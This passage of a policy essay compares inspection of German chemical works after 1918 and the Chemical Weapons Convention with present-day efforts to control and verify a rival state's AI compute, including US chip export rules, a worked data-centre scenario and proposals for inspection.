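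The experts agreed with Lefebure about inspection, and most of them had no connection with the British dye industry. But they judged each method by whether it could prevent gas warfare altogether, and objected that inspection would "only" delay it. Germany's slow return to mustard gas production in the 1930s suggests that delay is worth having. Elsewhere, the League of Nations report concedes that a ban on purely military substances would give some security, because an aggressor would begin the war with very little gas.

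The experts recommended that nobody should make or sell such substances without a government licence. They warned that any list of them would soon be out of date, because chemists would discover new poisons or find peaceful uses for old ones.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Convention, which governments signed in 1993, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model United Nations, points out that the rule applies whether or not the chemical is on any list. The Trench traces the first full version of this rule to the draft treaty of the disarmament conference whose experts had said that nobody could prove intention.

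The words about quantity partly solve that problem, because an inspector can check whether a firm's purchases, output and sales fit its stated business without knowing what its manager is thinking. If a works makes far more phosgene than its dyes require, the firm needs to explain why.

The Convention also requires closer monitoring of some chemicals than others. It sorts the most important ones into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The table applies the Convention's categories to substances that the German works made during the First World War.

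| Substance | Category | Yearly output a works must declare | Yearly output that permits routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | Schedule 1 (little or no peaceful use) | Almost any amount | Any declared facility |
| Thiodiglycol | Schedule 2 (limited peaceful use) | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
| Phosgene | Schedule 3 (large peaceful use) | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Ethyl chloride and many dye intermediates | Unscheduled organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes in all | Over 200 tonnes in all |
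| Chlorine, ammonia, nitric acid | None | None | None |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for research, medicine and testing protective equipment. Unscheduled organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, as many nerve and blister agents do, must be declared starting at 30 tonnes.

Under these rules, Bayer would have had to declare the phosgene plant that Norris saw in 1919, which could make about 360 tons a year. Inspectors could have visited it without arguing about the meaning of "special plant". BASF would have had to declare its thiodiglycol, an intermediate over which the Control Commission had no clear authority, and so would any firm that used more than a tonne of it.

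The Chemical Weapons Convention does much less to control the materials for explosives. It exempts plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, and it does not require anyone to declare ammonia or nitric acid, so Oppau's contribution to the German war effort would have fallen outside it. Chlorine does not have to be declared either, though using it as a weapon is illegal. The Convention's lists of chemicals also still go out of date. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in England.

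### Declarations and inspections today

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs the system. Article VI of the Convention requires every member to declare its relevant chemicals and facilities each year, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Unlike Germany's single disclosure under Article 172, these declarations also cover plans, so an inspector can compare what firms expected to do with what they did. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain reports its firms' planned activities with Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins, and their actual activities within 90 days of its end.

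Inspectors then visit a sample of the declared works. They give a phosgene plant or an ordinary organic works five days' notice and normally stay no longer than a day. Before the Covid-19 pandemic the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year, most of them at works making unscheduled organic chemicals. It cut the number during the pandemic and planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. It had evidently not returned to the old figure by March 2026, when the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for "restoring 241 industry inspections".

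The Control Commission made 200 inspections in one country in about a week. Its officers were searching for hidden weapons, whereas the OPCW mainly checks whether declarations are true, so it can manage with fewer visits. But a sample this small deters cheating only if firms and governments believe a visit might catch them. With five days' notice, a works could probably flush out its vessels and remove suspicious papers, although it would struggle to disguise a large plant. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, but no government did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

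### Consent, reciprocity and trade secrets

Germany accepted inspection in 1919 under threat of renewed war, but states join the OPCW voluntarily and pass laws requiring their own firms to report. Inspectors therefore seldom need to extract information from a hostile government. The obligations are also mutual, whereas Article 171 bound only Germany. British plants are now open to the same inspectors as German ones, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) thanks a German ambassador for chairing the council.

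Firms also have better protection for commercial information. In 1919 Bayer had only the inspectors' promise to respect its secrets. The OPCW has binding rules on what inspectors may ask for and who may read their reports, and a separate commission can hear disputes over breaches. OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the aim as disclosing enough to demonstrate compliance while protecting the rest. These rules answer much of the 1932 objection about trade secrets, though firms must still trust the inspectors with what they see.

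The weakness of inspection by consent is that it depends heavily on what governments choose to declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW's staff later concluded that its declaration was neither accurate nor complete. On 15 June 2026, a year and a half after the Assad government fell, the new authorities added facilities, munitions and storage sites that the old government had left out, according to SNHR (2026), a Syrian human rights group. Two weeks later, 19 of the 26 questions that the OPCW had raised were still open.

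The inspectors had detected the deception but could not end it while Assad ruled. Members had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this evidently did not persuade him to admit the deception. AP (2026) reported that in July 2026 the OPCW restored those rights and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stock, including materials for making a nerve agent. Because the case concerns a military programme, it is only indirect evidence about inspections of civilian works, but a government that wanted to convert a dye factory in secret could leave it off the list in the same way.

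## Comparison with controlling a rival's AI capacity

Researchers studying whether rival states could check each other's AI programmes have looked for precedents in arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) drew on nuclear treaties, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also considered the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Nobody seems to have used the Allied inspection of German chemical works as a precedent for AI, so specialists have not yet had a chance to criticise the comparison that follows.

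Controlling a rival's AI capacity involves controlling its compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. A data centre that ranks products for an online shop could also train a model for an army, much as the converters at Oppau could make ammonia for fertiliser or explosives. The Allies had defeated Germany and could threaten to occupy the Ruhr, but neither the United States nor China can send inspectors into the other's data centres against its will. A government can instead try to deny its rival the equipment, as the United States does with China, or the two can agree to inspections, which for AI exist only in proposals.

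### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. Distinguishability is how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, are developed separately and are deployed differently, and on how fast a civilian version can become a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper.

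When inspectors cannot easily tell civilian from military uses, they have to look more closely. When the technology is highly integrated, a close look also reveals trade secrets or weaknesses in unrelated weapons. States can often cope with one of these problems, but where both occur, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which governments reject almost any agreement. They give the example of anti-satellite weapons. During talks in 1978–79, the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans refused, and they struggled to find a way to let the Soviets verify that the shuttle was harmless.

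Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies. They rate chemical weapons as hard to distinguish from civilian chemistry but of narrow use to armies, which helps explain why governments could accept the inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They rate conventional explosives as easy to distinguish, whereas General Morgan could not see how the Control Commission was to tell war explosives from commercial ones. The two assessments differ because the study covers finished weapons and leaves out both means of production, such as an ammonia works, and components, such as a microprocessor. Applying it to Oppau and to AI chips therefore goes beyond its data, though Vaynman and Volpe expect that most of the technologies they left out would be both hard to distinguish and widely used.

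The table makes that extension.

| Property | Ammonia works after 1918 | AI data centre in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Same converters for fertiliser and explosives, separate plant for concentrated acid | Same chips for shopping, science and weapons design |
| Route to military use | Shared as far as dilute nitric acid | Shared as far as the trained model, and often beyond it |
| Deployment | Fertiliser and acid left the same works | Civilian and military customers can use the same building |
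| Conversion time | Seven months at Oppau in 1914–15, less once the acid plant existed | Hours to months, depending mainly on the network between chips |
| Civilian uses | Fertiliser, dyes, later motor fuel | Much of the economy |
| Military uses | Explosives and propellants | Intelligence, cyber operations, planning, weapons design |

It is hard to tell from outside what an ammonia plant or a data centre is being used for, but the two differ more in integration. An inspector who learned everything about Oppau would have learned BASF's valuable catalyst and converter design, but nothing about German banks or artillery. An inspector with full access to a large data centre might see the work of hundreds of customers, perhaps including banks, hospitals and the armed forces. Compute therefore lies deeper in the dead zone than ammonia did.

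Vaynman and Volpe also put AI there. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in source code that states would refuse to show. They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities, although governments could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

Their argument is most convincing against a treaty that bans military AI. It applies less well to a limit on the size of training runs, because large runs leave traces in chip purchases, buildings and electricity use. Their history of rockets also shows that how easily military and civilian technology can be told apart can change. In the mid-1960s American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles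 in hardened silos, where American analysts could easily tell them from space launchers, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

### Counting, copying and converting

An Allied officer could have counted BASF's huge converters at Oppau and Leuna in a few days. AI chips are harder to count, because a person can carry one in a bag and a large data centre has tens of thousands. But very few factories make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. Inspectors who counted chips as they left the factory would miss few, but they could miss many if they started after the chips had passed through several resellers.

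The number of chips is a better guide to AI capacity than the number of ammonia converters was to shell production, because ammonia still had to pass through acid and nitration plants before the army could use it. But engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations, so the same number of chips provides more AI capacity each year.

AI differs most from ammonia in how easily it can be copied. Even with stolen blueprints, catalyst samples and an official report, Brunner, Mond still had to build a works and learn to run it. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who obtains the file can run the model almost at once on suitable computers, without having to train it. BASF could frustrate its visitors by withholding what they could not see for themselves, but a developer whose weights have leaked has nothing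 comparable to withhold.

Many AI developers publish their models' weights. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the leading closed ones by about four months. A downloaded model does not contain the methods for making its successor, though people who only want to use the model do not need them. Those methods depend on training data and, like BASF's process, on unpublished techniques and experienced staff.

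### American chip controls on China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. It tries to keep the chips away from Chinese firms and mostly does not ask to inspect how those firms use the chips they have. The closest parallel from the First World War is the naval blockade that cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre.

The United States both loosened and tightened its policy in 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy on certain chips for China and Macau so that it would review license applications case by case rather than presume denial, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The most advanced chips remained banned. In November President Trump defended sales of the rest: "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to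 CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

By then Chinese firms had found a way round the ban. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that an October 2023 rule stopped them from buying the best chips through third countries but did not expressly stop them from renting time on chips there. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau itself had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service.

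The Bureau closed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A large amount means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a centre that already has the chips later begins to serve such a company on that scale, its owner or operator must also obtain a licence.

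The rule avoids the problem of distinguishability because it depends on who the customer is, and a customer's headquarters are much easier to establish than the purpose of its calculations. The one exception based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to users. These need no licence, but firms must report that they are using the exemption, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

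Enforcement depends mainly on paperwork. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. American officials can visit some foreign buyers with the host government's consent, but the rule creates no inspectorate to monitor how the chips are used. The United States also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

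The suspected violations are large. The United States suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers. If an eight-chip server cost about $300,000, that would be about 67,000 chips, nearly ninety times the new rule's threshold.

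The legal basis is also open to argument. The Bureau now says the ban has covered rented computing power since 2023, despite its earlier advice, and it had asked Congress for a law giving it this authority. The Allies likewise decided what counted as war material only after the deadline for surrendering it.

It is hard to say how much time denial gains. The four-month gap compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, so it does not measure this. But it does suggest that the gain is limited, because a Chinese firm with too few chips to train its own model can have one equal to today's best closed model in about four months, as long as developers keep publishing models of that quality. The firm would still lack the chips to run as many copies or experiments. Denial therefore probably affects how much AI China can use more than how good its best model is.

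### Security or commerce?

Anyone who remembers the American dye lobby of 1919 will notice who gains from the November rule. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. In announcing the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also declared a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

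The exemption is defensible on security grounds because American authorities can demand records from a company based in the United States and punish it if they are false, which is harder with a foreign一company. The rule also reduces American chip makers' sales in Southeast Asia, so it does not serve the industry as a whole. Lefebure's case for a British dye industry similarly combined security with commercial interest. It suited his employer but was not wrong about inspection. A Malaysian minister could accept that Chinese firms are evading the ban and still object to a remedy that favours American cloud companies.

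The exemption for recommender systems raises the opposite suspicion, that commercial interests have weakened a security measure. It spares online retailers and the data centres that serve them, but it relies on customers to keep doing the work they declared.

### A data centre changes its work

Suppose a Malaysian company rents all 10,000 H100 chips in its data centre to a Chinese online retailer, which uses them to recommend products. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. The American measure multiplies that 1,000 by the 16 bits, so each chip scores 16,000 and the centre scores 160 million. That is more than thirteen times the threshold, but the retailer's work is exempt.

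In June the retailer switches 3,000 of the chips to training a language model. Its engineers stop one program, copy in the training data and start another. This might take a day or two if fast cables already link the chips, and nobody would have to touch a machine. But if the company built a cheaper network suited only to recommendations, rewiring could take months. By comparison, Bayer needed about six weeks to convert a dye unit to TNT production, and workmen had to alter the plant.

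Chips in training commonly reach about 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, so the 3,000 would perform

3,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 10²³ calculations a day.

They would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest models of 2026 probably took many times as many, so this centre would produce a capable model but would not put the retailer among the leaders.

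On the day of the switch, the Malaysian company needs an American licence, because 3,000 chips are four times the threshold and the exemption no longer covers them. This rule is clearer than Article 169, which depended on what plant was "intended" for but did not define the test. But enforcing it requires somebody to notice the switch, and the chip supplier and the American government still see the same building, the same customer and an exemption report that was true when filed.

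The retailer could also stay within the limit, but with 700 chips it would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵. It might rent 700 chips in each of several data centres. To train one large model, though, it would have to link the centres, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the capacity of linked centres. It would not need to link them for work that splits easily into separate jobs, such as answering users' questions.

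### How agreed inspection would work

An agreement would need a rule that inspectors could check. Most of the detailed work on verification concerns very large training runs, because they need so many specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, so a government that got past one would still have to get past the others. The main elements are a chip registry, remote monitoring, site visits and checks on what the chips are doing.

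Each government would first declare its large data centres and the chips in them. Chip makers would report their sales, and inspectors would compare the two lists. Article 208 similarly required Germany to report the location of its arms factories "and their operations". Malaysia took a small step in this direction in November 2026, when its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

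A chip registry would be weakest on chips sold before it began. The Control Commission had the same problem because it lacked German figures for the war material that existed at the Armistice. An AI inspectorate would have to trace chips sold in earlier years, including smuggled ones, whose owners would have good reason not to report them.

Inspectors would then look for undeclared sites from a distance. AMC (2026), from a research centre at Uppsala University, proposes a global network to collect electricity-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from operators. The idea comes from the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. A large training centre uses a lot of electricity, but so do other data centres and aluminium smelters, so inspectors could use these signals to decide where to look but not to establish what a site is used for.

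AMC also proposes routine on-site inspections of the largest sites, and further visits when the network detects something odd or a member state asks for one. The inspectors could compare serial numbers with the registry and check for undeclared halls. At the Malaysian data centre they would find the 10,000 chips that were declared. If they checked nothing else, they would miss the change of use.

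Inspectors would therefore need to check the workload. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the retailer's recommendations account for 5 million of these, the operator has 2.2 million to explain. It could claim that the other chips were idle, as Bayer could have claimed about its diphosgene vessels, but an H100 uses up to 700 watts when busy and far less when idle. If 3,000 chips had been running hard, the electricity meter would show about two megawatts that this claim could not explain. The operator could account for the electricity by claiming instead that the retailer had been busier than usual.

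Inspectors could test that claim if the operator kept sealed records of what each chip was calculating at random moments. They would choose some of these records, repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trusted and compare the results. If 30 per cent of the chips were doing undeclared work and their records failed this test, ten random checks would have about a 3 per cent chance of missing them all. If only 1 per cent were, the inspectors would need about 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching one.

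This would work only if the operator could not forge the records or keep some chips out of the sample. It would also bring inspectors close to the customers' secrets. Cryptographers can prove that a calculation took place without revealing its contents, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the methods applied to AI models so far do not hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. *Governing dual-use technologies* mentions another possibility, hardware that would alert an international authority if it detected unauthorised code or networking. A government would need to be sure that its rival had not built anything else into that hardware.

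These later steps are the least tested. Data centres already meter electricity and keep lists of equipment, so a trial registry would need little new technology. Nobody has publicly shown that sealed records or reporting chips would work against a government that is determined to cheat and whose own engineers run the data centre.

Even a sound workload check could show only that the retailer was training a large model, not whether the model was for commercial or military use, because the same model might write advertisements and find weaknesses in an enemy's software. An inspector in 1920 could at least follow ammonia to a shell-filling factory. An AI agreement would do better to limit the size of training runs, or require tests before a model's release, than to rely on what the developer intends the model for.

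### Who could demand a visit

Governments have found it hard to agree on the right to inspect, and even harder to use that right once they have it. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

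*Governing dual-use technologies* credits the power to make challenge inspections with a crucial role in the success of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no member used it in the first 25 years. An unused power can still deter cheating, but AMC concludes from the lack of challenge inspections that states avoid accusing a country with a powerful friend. AMC proposes that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection.

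That would spare governments an awkward choice, but it would also produce false alarms. If the network monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each month, it would trigger 120 needless inspections a year, more than half as many as the industry inspections the OPCW planned for 2025. A government could also deliberately make its data centres behave oddly to keep the inspectors busy.

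*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, recommends a more modest start, giving priority to bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories while preparing for an international body. Under these agreements, a few resident inspectors might learn more than a large visiting party, for the same reason that the Control Commission kept officers in Essen. The laboratory would have to trust the inspectors with its model weights, which they could copy far more quickly than a drawing of a converter.

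### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the two sides to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that Beijing calls the subject AI. Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither statement mentions limits or inspection.

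In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the work had begun and that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Sharing a test method gives the other side much less access than letting it watch the test.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes specialists who expect the channel to be little more than a notification system. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September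 summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

The incident channel comes close to what Vaynman and Volpe recommend, since it deals with what AI systems do rather than with each country's capacity. Neither side would learn from it how many chips the other had. But officials who learned to exchange sensitive technical information about accidents would have some of the experience that an inspection agreement would require.

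### Does general-purpose capacity escape control?

German history largely supports pessimism about controlling a rival's AI capacity. The convertible-plant rule spared most of the dye and fertiliser industries, and compute has more civilian uses than either. Any exemption broad enough to protect the economy would therefore cover most of the capacity that worries a rival, and the operator could change its use overnight. Better methods would also reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needed, so a limit that was strict when signed might be useless five years later. Even countries that complied fully could obtain such models from published weights.

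The argument is very strong against a permanent ban on military AI but weaker against more modest aims, such as delay. Bayer's ordinary vessels escaped control, but Germany still needed 41 months to obtain mustard gas from its new works at Ammendorf. Modern chemical inspectors can also monitor dual-use substances by checking whether the quantities fit a firm's stated business. AI inspectors might be able to use the scale of computing in a similar way. A government cannot hide 100,000 chips among office computers, and if leading models continue to need that much computing, inspectors can set a size limit and leave smaller users alone. They would have to revise the limit regularly as methods improved.

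The part of the objection about speed has no good answer. If a data centre can switch to different work in a day and finish a training run in three months, a yearly visit is of little use. Inspectors would need continuous records, and governments would need to decide in advance what they would do if the records stopped.

### Is compute easier to limit than nitrogen was?

Optimists can point to the supply of chips. Germany had three other sources of nitrogen at home when the blockade cut off saltpetre, but nobody has three independent ways of making an advanced AI chip. The work requires machines from a single Dutch supplier and skills concentrated in a few companies, most of them in countries friendly to the United States. A few governments could therefore slow the growth of a rival's compute, or record almost every new chip, without entering a foreign factory. The Allies had no such choke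 point for nitrogen after Oppau opened.

The November rule already uses this position. It narrows the ways chip factories and packaging firms can show that a design from certain foreign customers falls outside the controls, so it can prevent some chips from being made. Chips also age, and a country that cannot replace them falls behind as newer ones get faster.

But the same blockade also shows that a choke point can be short-lived. It led the German government to pay for ammonia works that replaced Chilean saltpetre within a few years, and China has a similar reason to pay for its own chip industry. China may take longer, because BASF already had a working ammonia process in 1914, whereas China has to reproduce machinery that ASML and its suppliers took decades to develop. BASF's monopoly of synthetic ammonia, another choke point, also ended within about a decade.

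Concentrated supply also helps the United States deny chips to China more than it helps the two countries reach an agreement. China would have little reason to trust a registry based on sales records from US allies, especially if Washington used the same records to decide which shipments to stop. The records would also omit every chip that China makes for itself in response to the ban. If the two governments ever want a registry, they could build a fairly complete one while nearly all advanced chips still come from a few known factories. Once China has a large supply of its own, inspectors would have to start from whatever China chose to declare.
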